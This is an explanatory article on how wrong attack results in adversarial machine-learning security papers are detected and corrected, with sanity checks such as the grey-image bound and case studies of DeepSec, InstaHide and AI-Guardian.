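# How Wrong Attack Results in Machine Learning Security Papers Are Found and Corrected

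## What an attack result is and how it gets published

Machine learning security is the study of how someone can deliberately make a trained model fail and how to prevent it. Much of the field's evidence consists of attack results, which are reported measurements of how often an attack succeeds against a model or a defence, or of how much accuracy the model keeps under attack. Researchers use these numbers to decide which defences deserve more work, but the numbers have often been wrong. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that most papers proposing a defence quickly turn out to be incorrect. People who attack defences also make mistakes, which can make a defence look worse than it is.

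Most of this history concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label. The basic vocabulary comes from there.

### One hundred images

Suppose a researcher has 100 test photographs and a classifier that labels 89 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 89%. For each photograph, she then searches for a slight change to the pixels that makes the classifier mislabel it, changing no pixel value by more than 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier still labels 62 of the photographs correctly under this attack, and that share, 62%, is its robust accuracy.

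These figures are close to real ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) measured an accuracy of 88.9% before a standard attack and 61.8% after it. They used 100 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The defence makes random choices each time it classifies an image, so they averaged ten runs, which is why the percentages have decimals.

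The 27 altered photographs that the classifier now gets wrong are adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. If $x$ is an image with true label $y$ and $f$ is the classifier, an adversarial example $x'$ satisfies $f(x') \neq y$ while the distance $\|x' - x\|$ stays small. This definition describes an untargeted attack, where any wrong label counts. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which is harder. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), papers that propose attacks usually report targeted results and papers that propose defences usually report untargeted ones, because targeted attacks are harder to achieve and untargeted attacks are harder to defend against.

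This example has two possible success rates. The attack flipped 27 of the 89 images that the classifier had classified correctly, which is 30%. But 38 of the 100 images are misclassified after the attack, and some papers would report 38%. The choice can matter a lot. Zhang and colleagues give a 52% success rate for the same standard attack on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes. The defended model's clean accuracy there was only 64%, so about 36 of those 52 percentage points are mistakes the model made without any attack.

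### The rules of the attack

The number 8/255 is the perturbation bound, usually written $\varepsilon$, which is the largest change the attacker may make to any colour value of a pixel. Computers commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value in the picture by up to 8. This is an $\ell_\infty$ bound, which limits the largest single change but not how many pixels change. An $\ell_2$ bound instead limits the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

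Notation varies from paper to paper. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the same bound as $\varepsilon = 8$, on the 0–255 scale, while Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write 0.031 and explain it as 8/256. The difference between 255 and 256 is harmless, but passing 8 to code that expects pixels between 0 and 1 removes the bound.

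A perturbation bound is one part of a threat model, the stated rules for the attacker. Carlini and colleagues divide these rules into goals (any wrong label, or a chosen one), capabilities (what the attacker may change and by how much) and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the model, its parameters and the defence. A black-box attacker does not know these but may be able to send queries and see the answers. Papers in this literature assume a white-box attacker by default. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows all of its design except a small, replaceable secret such as a key. A defence that picks fresh random numbers for each input can meet that standard, provided the attacker knows how it picks them.

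An attack has to stay within the defence's threat model too. If a paper claims that its defence is robust to changes of $\ell_2$ size up to 1.5, an attack paper has to find adversarial examples within 1.5. An example outside that limit may reveal something useful about the defence, but Carlini and colleagues do not count it as a break, since nobody claimed that the defence would withstand it.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers do not limit themselves to $\varepsilon$, and they call the threat model highly limited. They argue that it is still useful because a model that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones, and because a precise rule produces claims that an experiment can contradict.

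### Why the measured number is a ceiling

Strictly, robust accuracy is a worst-case quantity. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define it as the fraction of data points that the classifier gets right for all allowed perturbations. For $N$ test images with labels $y_i$ that is

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(x_i + \delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \,\big].$$

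Checking every $\delta$ is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers run an attack, which tries only some perturbations. If the attack finds one that works, the model is not robust on that image, but if it finds none, the image may be safe or the search may have been poor. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound, and "62% robust accuracy" means that the true figure is at most 62%. In the case of Zhang and colleagues, a stronger attack on the same model lowered the figure to about 11%.

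As a result, a critic needs only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that no attack can, as Athalye and colleagues point out. The upper bound holds only if every adversarial example in the count obeys the threat model. If some of them exceed $\varepsilon$, the measured figure can fall below the true one, so it is no longer a reliable upper bound.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) tabulated 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, all tested at a perturbation bound of 8/255. Their mean robust accuracy was 53.44%. The best reached 75.28%, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%. A claim of 90% robust accuracy at this bound would therefore exceed the best of these models by almost 15 percentage points.

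### Projected gradient descent

The search usually uses gradients. A classifier has a loss, a number that grows as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct label. The common choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the pixels to raise it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels gives the direction in which a small change to all the pixel values at once raises the loss fastest.

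Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the standard attack, turns this into a loop:

1. Start from a random point within $\varepsilon$ of the original image $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Clip: return any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original to the nearest allowed value, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
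5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps, then check whether the classifier gets the result wrong.

Steps 2 to 4 in one line are

$$x_{i+1} = \text{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big),$$

where Proj is the clipping. (The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" is a misnomer that has stuck.)

If a pixel has an original value of 120 on the 0–255 scale and the bound is 8, the attack may change it to any value from 112 to 128. Suppose the step is 2, the random start is 123, and the gradient points upward three times in a row. The value goes to 125, then 127, then 129, which clipping reduces to 128. The limits stay at 112 and 128 because the attacker measures them from the original 120, not from the result of the last step. A program that measures them from the last step can let the value drift far outside the bound, even though each step appears to obey it.

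The number of steps in an attack affects the result. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on adversarial examples (adversarial training), then ran three attacks on it at the same bound of 8. The model's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% after a single large gradient step, 50.0% after seven PGD steps of size 2, and 45.8% after twenty. A paper that reported only the single-step attack would have overstated the model's robustness by at least ten points.

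### Gradient masking and its two remedies

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it works poorly when that gradient is uninformative. When a classifier is extremely confident, $p_y$ is so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is almost zero, and the computer rounds it to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) took a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem and divided its raw scores by a constant. This changes none of the model's decisions, since the highest score stays the highest. PGD had been ineffective on the original model, but after the division it gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

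The general term for this is gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues sorted the cases caused by a defence's design into three types. Shattered gradients are absent or wrong, typically because the defence contains an operation with no usable gradient. Stochastic gradients occur when the defence makes random choices, so each gradient reflects only one draw. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from backpropagating through a very long computation, which the attacker can sometimes avoid by rewriting the problem in other variables. Of nine defences presented at one 2018 conference as robust to white-box attacks, seven relied on at least one of these effects. Athalye and colleagues' new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

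The remedy for shattered gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Imagine a defence that rounds every pixel to one of sixteen levels before classification. Rounding is a staircase: flat nearly everywhere, so its slope is zero, and the chain rule multiplies the whole gradient by that zero. With BPDA the attacker runs the real defence forwards, staircase included, but when she computes the gradient backwards she replaces the staircase with a smooth function that resembles it. If the preprocessing step $g$ changes its input only a little, so that $g(x) \approx x$, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, with slope 1:

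$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack often needs more steps to succeed. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on the forward pass as well as the backward pass, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

For stochastic gradients the remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT). It comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), where the problem was to make adversarial examples that survive a change of angle or viewpoint. The attacker samples the randomness $n$ times and averages:

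$$\text{averaged gradient} = \frac{\nabla_x f(x; r_1) + \nabla_x f(x; r_2) + \dots + \nabla_x f(x; r_n)}{n}.$$

Here $r_1$ to $r_n$ are separate draws of the defence's random choices, and $f(x; r_1)$ is the classifier's output on $x$ under the first draw. Averaging the gradients cancels most of the noise and keeps the directions that help on average. Each step then needs $n$ gradient computations instead of one. Zhang and colleagues found that the attack on their randomised defence needed many draws, but that using more than 100 brought no consistent gain.

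### Adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

To use BPDA or EOT, an attacker must examine the defence and work out what is blocking her attack. An attack designed for the particular defence under test is called an adaptive attack. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) uses a toy cipher to explain why adaptive attacks are needed. A designer encrypts messages by shifting each letter 13 places, and an attacker reads them by shifting back 13. When the designer changes the shift to 14, the old attack fails every time, but the cipher is as weak as before. Similarly, a defence that stops earlier attacks may be no harder to break with an attack adapted to it.

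Researchers who try an adaptive attack may not find a good one. Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks by the researchers who proposed them, and got past all thirteen using published techniques. No single strategy worked on every defence, and they conclude that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

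Automation can provide only a minimum test of a new defence. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack for this purpose. It runs a fixed set of four attacks, including two improved forms of PGD and one that uses no gradients, and needs no tuning. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool behind the RobustBench leaderboard. Croce and colleagues, who founded the leaderboard, excluded randomised defences, defences with zero gradients and defences that run an optimisation loop on each input, because they had no standard test they could trust for these.

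### From preprint to conference

An attack result usually reaches readers first as a preprint on arXiv, a public server where moderators screen papers without peer review. By 2018 Carlini had counted over 200 defence papers on arXiv, and the top three entries on an early version of the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 listed arXiv as their venue.

Authors then submit the paper to a conference, often around the same time as they post it. The three leading general machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, handle much of their reviewing on OpenReview, a website where anyone can read the reviews and the authors' replies if the conference's policy allows it. Security conferences, such as USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, usually keep reviews confidential, so outsiders see the accepted paper but little of the discussion behind it. Acceptance at either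 kind of conference means that a few independent reviewers found the work interesting and sound, as reviewers did for all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated.

Many authors also publish their code, and for attack results this can matter more than the review, because other people can then run the attack or the defence. Mądry and colleagues released theirs with an open challenge to break their models. Tramèr and colleagues could get the source code for all thirteen defences they attacked, either publicly or on request, and they read it alongside the papers to look for weaknesses. Before submitting their paper, they wrote to every group whose defence they had attacked and offered to share code or adversarial examples. Every group acknowledged that the attacks worked, except one that did not respond to the first message.

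## What makes an attack result wrong

A successful attack produces an altered image, which anyone can check without knowing how the attacker found it. They compare it with the original to confirm that no pixel value changed by more than $\varepsilon$, look at it to confirm that the correct label hasn't changed, and run the model to see whether it gives a different label. If the defence makes random choices, they run the model several times. A failed attack leaves no image to check, and the failure looks the same whether the original image was safe or the search was poor.

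How much a failure is worth depends on how good the attack is. Suppose an image is as likely as not to have an adversarial example within the bound. If the attack finds existing adversarial examples 99% of the time, its failure raises the probability that the image is safe from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.01} \approx 99\%.$$

If it finds them only 10% of the time, its failure raises the probability to about 53%. Yet in both cases the researcher counts the image as correctly classified under attack, so it adds the same amount to her robust accuracy.

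A successful attack is a valid result even if the attack is weak. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) designed a test that flags weak attacks and applied it to thirteen published defences. For four of these, even the improved attack that broke the defence failed the test. Those four breaks are still valid because the adversarial examples were real.

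One misclassified image rarely contradicts a paper. A claim of 60% robust accuracy on 1,000 test images already allows for 400 errors under attack, so a critic has to show that the model gets at least 401 wrong.

### Defences as theorems

Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. Suppose someone presents a long proof that P ≠ NP, a conjecture which implies that certain problems have no fast algorithm. A sceptic could refute the proof by writing such an algorithm, but would normally just point to an error in it. Critics of defences usually have to do the equivalent of writing the algorithm, because other researchers accept a break only when they see the adversarial examples. Zimmermann and colleagues think that a flaw in the evaluation should be enough. Such a flaw would remove the reason for believing that the defence works, though it would not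 show that the defence fails.

This puts the burden of proof in the right place, but the comparison overstates what an evaluation can establish. A correct proof settles its theorem permanently, whereas researchers can evaluate a defence flawlessly with the best attacks of the day and still reach a conclusion that a better attack disproves a year later. Zimmermann and colleagues accept this about their own test, which they describe as only a necessary condition. The comparison is literally true only for certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, and in 2022 these were still less robust than adversarial training.

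Flawed evaluations also differ from flawed proofs in the size of their errors. A proof with a gap proves nothing, but a flawed evaluation may be wrong by half a percentage point or by sixty, and nobody knows which until someone reruns it. A mathematician can find the bad line by reading the proof, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues concede that readers have few ways to spot a flawed evaluation without studying the code.

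### Two directions and four causes

An attack result can be understated or overstated. It is understated if the attack was weaker than it could have been, so the defence looks safer than it is. It is overstated if the attack gets credit for success it did not achieve under the stated rules, so the target looks weaker than it is. Overstated results are easier to catch if the attackers release their adversarial examples, because a reader can check each one. An understated result consists of failed attempts, so to show that it is wrong, a reader has to find a better attack or a fault in the old one.

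Errors in either direction have four main causes: a bug in the code, a badly chosen or badly tuned attack, a violation of the threat model, and a metric that does not measure what the paper claims.

Zimmermann and colleagues found a bug in the published evaluation of a defence by Sarkar and colleagues. The model used batch normalisation, in which a layer rescales its inputs using running averages. These averages should stay fixed once training ends, but the evaluation code let them keep changing, so the model behaved differently while under attack. Zimmermann and colleagues froze the averages and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. Robust accuracy fell from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less. They made both changes together, so these figures do not separate the effect of fixing the bug from that of the extra steps.

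A bug can also be in how a researcher calls an attack, even when the attack itself works correctly. In the evaluation of a defence by Sen and colleagues, the code set the attack to move each image away from the label the model had predicted instead of the true label. When the model had already misclassified an image, the attack pushed it away from a wrong label and sometimes onto the right one, which raised the accuracy under attack.

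An attack can run exactly as intended and still give a wrong result because it was badly chosen. Yang and colleagues proposed a defence that pairs a classifier with a detector. The detector rejects suspicious inputs, so an attacker has to fool the classifier and also get past the detector. The original evaluation used an attack that wasn't designed to evade the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote one that targeted both, and robust accuracy dropped from the reported 99% to below 12%.

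Departing from the threat model can make an attack's reported success too high or too low. An attacker who changes pixels by more than the bound allows will overstate her success. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* reports that *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* did this, with some changes of 160/255 under a bound of 8/255. An attacker who uses less access than the threat model allows will understate her success.

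The last cause is misinterpreting a correctly measured number. In the earlier example with 100 images, reporting that the attack flipped 38% of them would include 11 mistakes that the classifier made without any attack. An attack that predicts whether a text was in a model's training data can also score well merely because the texts in the training data differ in date or topic from those outside it.

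### Complaints that do not show an error

Only some complaints about an attack result show that it is wrong. One way to sort them is by what would repair the paper. If the repair requires rerunning or recomputing something and reporting a different number, the result is wrong. If the number can stay and only the sentence about it has to change, the result is correct but described too broadly. If both sides accept the number and its description but disagree about whether the attacker is worth worrying about, the dispute is over the threat model.

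A failure to reproduce a result does not by itself show that the original was wrong. The two teams may have obtained different numbers because one of them made a mistake, because their software differed, or by chance, and someone has to find the cause first. A number can also reproduce reliably and still be wrong, as happened with DeepSec.

### DeepSec

DeepSec is a software platform for comparing attacks and defences. Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) re-implemented many of both, ran them against each other and presented the results in *DEEPSEC* at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini (2019) called the project's goals laudable but its results "fundamentally flawed and misleading". He argued mainly that Ling and colleagues had made their adversarial examples for undefended models, that some of their implementations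 were faulty, and that they had averaged robustness over attacks.

The faulty implementations are the clearest errors. One was an implementation of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single large gradient step. Ling and colleagues reported that, at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, it succeeded 30.4% of the time on a model trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Carlini's implementation succeeded 66% of the time on the same model. An unfinished draft of Carlini's critique describes a check that does not rely on his implementation. He generated adversarial examples with CleverHans, a public library of attacks, and ran DeepSec's original model on the saved images. The model misclassified 61% of them.

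Carlini also ran DeepSec's FGSM code 16 times and got a mean success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. The published 30.4% is within one standard deviation of that mean, so the number reproduces. It is still wrong, because the other implementation's 66% is almost five standard deviations above the mean. In the draft, Carlini had complained that rerunning the code gave 38.3%, which he called a statistically significant deviation from the published number. The finished critique omits that complaint, and a gap of that size between two runs is not unusual when the standard deviation is 6.8 points.

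Carlini's evidence on the other attacks varies in strength. For JSMA, he compared DeepSec's 76% success rate with 95% from the official implementation. For PGD, he compared DeepSec's 82.4% with the 100% in earlier work, which is weaker evidence because the earlier researchers had attacked a different model. He examined four attacks and one defence, and found at least one significant flaw in each.

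Here the mistakes made a defence, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, look worse. Mądry and colleagues trained only on adversarial examples, used a large model and, for MNIST, made 83 passes through the training data. Ling and colleagues mixed in clean images, used a smaller model and stopped after 20 passes. They then ranked an older, weaker form of adversarial training above the Mądry defence. Carlini says only that the differences in implementation may explain this ranking, but either way Ling and colleagues did not test the defence as Mądry and colleagues designed it.

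Averaging over attacks is an error of measurement. Suppose one defence keeps 90% accuracy under two attacks and 0% under a third, while another keeps 50% under all three. The first has the higher average, 60% against 50%, but an attacker would simply use the third attack, and the first defence would then protect nothing. Even the lowest of the three figures can be too generous, since different attacks may succeed on different images. Let $c_{i,a}$ be 1 if the model classifies image $i$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 if it does not. With $N$ images and $A$ attacks,

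$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_a c_{i,a} \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_{i,a} \;\le\; \frac{1}{A}\sum_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_{i,a}.$$

The left-hand quantity is the share of images that survive every attack, which is the closest of the three to robust accuracy. The middle one is the accuracy under the single best attack, and the right-hand one is the kind of average that Ling and colleagues used, though they also averaged over threat models. No real attacker behaves as their score assumes. As Carlini describes it, a defence that scores 60% resists 60% of the time when the attacker picks a threat model at random, with a 50% chance of an $\ell_\infty$ bound and a 45% chance of an $\ell_2$ bound, and then picks an attack at random.

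Some of the percentages also had different denominators. Two of the attacks push an image towards the class to which the model gives the lowest probability, one in a single step and the other in many. Ling and colleagues tested each attack against adversarial training using only the images that had already fooled the undefended model. There were 134 of these out of 1,000 for the single-step attack and 1,000 for the many-step attack. The reported success rates of 39% for the single-step attack and 16.3% for the many-step attack therefore correspond to about 52 and 163 images, so the cruder single-step attack had the higher rate even though it fooled the defended model with fewer images.

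The remaining charge against DeepSec concerns undefended models, and it is the one Ling and colleagues contested. In the instructions for their code, the user trains ordinary models, generates adversarial examples against them and saves the images, then prepares the defended models and measures how well they classify the saved images. Ling and colleagues replied to Carlini that their paper had stated a non-adaptive setting, meaning that they did not tailor attacks to each defence. Carlini answered that the abstract and the conclusions omitted this.

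Adding a few words to the abstract would settle that part of the disagreement, but the paper also described its setting as "non-adaptive and white-box", and "white-box" is inaccurate. In a non-adaptive white-box test, the researcher runs a standard attack such as PGD, unmodified, on the defended model, using that model's own gradients. Ling and colleagues instead tested the defended model on images made for a different model. This is a transfer attack, which requires no access to the defended model. The measurements are valid if they are labeled as transfer results, and Carlini accepts that the tables show something about how well adversarial examples transfer.

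Not all of the conclusions hold after the change of name. According to Carlini's draft, Ling and colleagues wrote that all state-of-the-art defences were "more or less effective against existing attacks". The finished critique quotes only "more or less", leaving out the qualification "against existing attacks". The claim is wrong even with that qualification because, as Carlini notes, several attacks that existed in 2019 reduced most of these defences to 0% robustness. It would be accurate if it were about the images that Ling and colleagues had replayed.

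Carlini also complained that Ling and colleagues had tested defences outside the threat models they were designed for. Mądry and colleagues, for example, designed their CIFAR-10 defence only for $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to about 0.031, but Ling and colleagues also attacked it under other distance measures. Carlini's remedy is to state that the threat model has changed, so this is also a problem of wording.

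### InstaHide and claims too vague to be wrong

Carlini could test DeepSec's numbers because Ling and colleagues had said what they measured and published their code. Some security claims give a critic less to work with. In *InstaHide* (2020), Huang, Song, Li and Arora proposed a way for several parties, such as hospitals, to train a shared model on private images without revealing them. This is a defence of privacy, so an attacker succeeds by recovering the images, not by causing a wrong label. Each party scales its pixel values to lie between −1 and 1, blends a private image with several others, and flips the sign of each pixel value at random:

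$$\tilde{x} = \sigma \odot (\lambda_1 x_1 + \lambda_2 x_2 + \dots + \lambda_k x_k).$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the images, $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_k$ are random weights that add up to 1, and $\sigma$ is a random pattern of +1s and −1s that multiplies the blend pixel by pixel.

InstaHide, an image-blending scheme, won second place in the Bell Labs Prize in December 2020. Carlini (2020), in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, objected that its inventors had called it private without defining privacy, so no experiment could show them to be wrong. He contrasted this with differential privacy, a formal standard under which nobody can tell from the output whether a particular person's data was in the training set. A critic can try to show that a scheme violates that definition. InstaHide's inventors had proved only that there is some collection of images for which undoing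 the blend is hard. Carlini accepts this theorem but points out that it implies nothing about ordinary photographs.

His charge is slightly too strong. InstaHide also conjectured that extracting information about the private images would take on the order of $N^{k-2}$ steps, where $N$ is the number of public images available for blending. With a million public images and $k = 6$, that is $10^{24}$ steps. An attack can contradict a conjecture like this only after someone specifies what counts as extracting information and how many encoded images the attacker sees.

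Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) set a public contest, *InstaHide Challenge*, for which they encoded 100 private images 50 times each, with $k = 6$, and invited anyone to reconstruct the originals from the 5,000 results. According to Carlini, they released it four months after the InstaHide paper had begun to circulate. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *An Attack on InstaHide*, exploited the repetition. They trained a neural network to recognise when two encodings contain the same private image, grouped the encodings, and then solved for the pixels. The contest's leaderboard lists the best version of this attack with a similarity score of 0.90, where 1 means an identical image, and a running time of about 12 hours on a graphics processor.

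Carlini and colleagues also solved the contest in a different way. The code drew its random signs from an ordinary random number generator, whose internal state an attacker can work out, so they could undo the sign flips, and this attack scored 0.98. Huang and colleagues list it on the leaderboard with a note that it exploits a bug in the implementation and is not fundamental to InstaHide. The note is fair, since a better generator would stop this attack, but it does not apply to the other one.

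The InstaHide team replied that they had never meant the scheme to be as strong as the encryption used for critical systems, and that an attack needing hours on powerful hardware was not yet cost-effective in the settings they had in mind. They argued that the attack would probably fail if each image were encoded only about ten times, and that it did not apply when the attacker sees only the updates sent during training, not the encoded images. Carlini answered that renting the hardware for the 12-hour attack would cost less than $20, and that the team had stated the lower standard only after the break, never in the paper. The points about fewer encodings and hidden images are reasonable ones about the threat model, but the team raised them after the attack. If the original paper had stated a threat model, readers would have known in advance whether this attack counted.

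Carlini's post also needed corrections. He had complained that the authors had not withdrawn from the prize and had left his team's solution off the leaderboard for a month. Within two days he added updates saying that they had since posted the solution and had told him they disclosed the attack to the prize committee before the award. He also praised the first author, a doctoral student, for careful experiments and correct, readable code.

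Later work did not settle what InstaHide protects. *On InstaHide, Phase Retrieval, and Sparse Matrix Factorization* examines whether the scheme is provably secure and describes the answer as "quite subtle". It relates the question to phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a signal from its magnitudes alone. An attacker faces roughly this problem because InstaHide randomly flips signs. In *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2022) found that adding data augmentation (random alterations to the training images) to the scheme easily defeats the attack by Carlini and colleagues. They then developed a new attack and concluded that the augmented version is not secure either.

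## Errors a reviewer can see, and why review misses them

A critic usually has to run code to show that an attack result is wrong. But some results break a mathematical limit or contradict other numbers in the same paper, and a reader can see this from the tables and plots. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted one defence paper with such results in 2023 and another in 2024.

### The grey image

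If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the perturbation bound is 0.5, an attacker can turn every image in the test set into the same plain grey rectangle without exceeding the bound. She raises black pixels from 0 to 0.5 and lowers white pixels from 1 to 0.5, and all other pixels need a smaller change.

The classifier has to give this rectangle some label, say "3". It will then be right about the images that were originally 3s and wrong about all the others. If $p_c$ is the share of test images that belong to class $c$, then

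$$\text{robust accuracy at } \varepsilon = 0.5 \;\le\; \max_c \, p_c .$$

With ten equally common classes, the limit is 10%. The MNIST test set is slightly uneven, with 1,135 ones among its 10,000 images, so a classifier that labels the grey rectangle "1" would score 11.35%. Choosing the label at random doesn't help, because the expected score is an average of the class shares, which can't exceed the largest share.

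Carlini and colleagues included this limit in their 2019 guidance for researchers building defences and for reviewers. The attack needs no gradients, queries or knowledge of the defence, so the limit holds for any classifier, including one whose details are secret.

When a researcher chooses to report robust accuracy at a bound of 0.5, a grey rectangle can count as an adversarial example of a 7, because the definition covers every change within the bound. The rectangle is no longer a picture of a 7, and no human could pass the test either, which is a good reason not to use a bound of 0.5.

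If a paper reports 90% accuracy under attack at a perturbation bound of 0.5, that figure is a valid upper bound on the true accuracy but a useless one, because the true accuracy can't be much above 10%. The reported figure does show that the attack did far worse than sending the same grey picture every time. A reader then has little reason to trust that attack at 0.1 or 0.3, where no such limit makes a failure obvious.

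The argument doesn't hold for slightly smaller bounds. At 0.49, the attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.49 and lower a white one only to 0.51. If an image has only pure black and pure white pixels, a classifier that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 recovers the original exactly, so high accuracy on such images is possible at 0.49 but not at 0.5. The limit also applies only if the classifier must return a label. A defence that may refuse suspicious inputs could refuse the grey rectangle, and its designers could reasonably count that as a success.

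If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each one by up to 1, she can replace any image with a real photograph of something else, so a working attack should succeed every time. For $\ell_2$ changes on MNIST, Carlini and colleagues point out that the median distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so it isn't plausible that a defence withstands typical changes larger than that.

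### Numbers that have to be in order

Other checks compare two results from the same paper. An attacker with a bound of 0.3 may make every change that an attacker with a bound of 0.1 may make, and more. She may also leave the image alone. So

$$\text{clean accuracy} \;\ge\; \text{robust accuracy at } 0.1 \;\ge\; \text{robust accuracy at } 0.3 .$$

True robust accuracy always obeys this ordering. Measured accuracy violates it only if the attack missed an adversarial example that was available. If an attack succeeds on an image at 0.1 and fails at 0.3, the researcher could have reused the adversarial example from 0.1.

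An attack with many steps should also beat one with a single step, as it did against the model that Mądry and colleagues trained. Carlini and colleagues call iterative attacks strictly more powerful, but this ordering is slightly less reliable than the one above, because a badly tuned iterative attack can miss an adversarial example that a single large step happens to reach. A researcher who sees this can reduce the step size or keep the better of the two results, so there is no good reason for a published table to show the many-step attack doing worse.

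An attacker who knows the whole model can do anything an outsider can, so if attacks that use no gradients beat attacks that use them, the usual explanation is gradient masking. When the gradient-based attacks do better, the result is less informative for defences that make random choices, because gradient-free attacks tend to do badly against those anyway.

Small reversals can be due to chance. If a defence uses randomness and the test has 1,000 images, an accuracy near 90% can move by about a percentage point between runs. A reversal can also occur without any mistake when the two accuracies are measured on different sets of images. Some researchers attack only the images that the model originally classified correctly, so accuracy under attack starts at 100% and can end above a clean accuracy of 84%. This is legitimate as long as they say so.

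These checks come from a longer checklist that Carlini and colleagues call "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They note that a useless defence could pass every item and that some of the strongest defences, including that of Mądry and colleagues, do not satisfy every item. The orderings that follow from the definition of robust accuracy are stricter than most items on the list, because no property of a defence can explain a large violation of them.

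### AI-Guardian

*AI-Guardian* (Zhu, Zhang and Chen, 2023) proposed a defence built on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour trained into a model and set off by a particular pattern called a trigger. Attackers normally use backdoors, but here the defenders install their own and attach its secret trigger to every image the model receives. The trigger makes the model return its labels in a scrambled order, which the system then unscrambles. Zhu and colleagues found that the model's response to the trigger usually overrode an attacker's changes to the image. They reported that the defence cut the average success rate of attacks from 97.3% to 3.2% and reduced accuracy on images that had not been attacked by only 0.9%.

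The paper also reported results for very large perturbations. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023) gives the reported attack success rate as no more than 30% at a bound of 2.0, while the blog post *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) gives it as about 30% at a bound of 2.5. Pixel values cannot exceed 1, so either bound lets the attacker submit any image, and the success rate should be 100%.

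Accuracy could not exceed 11.35% even if the bounds were in rescaled units. Programs often rescale MNIST pixels before classification by subtracting 0.1307 and dividing by 0.3081. Bounds of 2.0 and 2.5 in those units would correspond to about 0.62 and 0.77 on the ordinary scale. Both are above 0.5, so an attacker could still turn any image into the grey rectangle.

Some attacks also succeeded less often when they were allowed to change pixels more. On MNIST, AutoPGD (one of the improved forms of PGD in AutoAttack) succeeded 20% of the time at a bound of 0.75 and less than 10% of the time at 1.0. Carlini reports that every plot in the same figure had several such reversals. A larger bound should not lower the success rate, whatever the defence does, because an attacker who is allowed to change pixels by 1.0 can submit the images that worked at 0.75.

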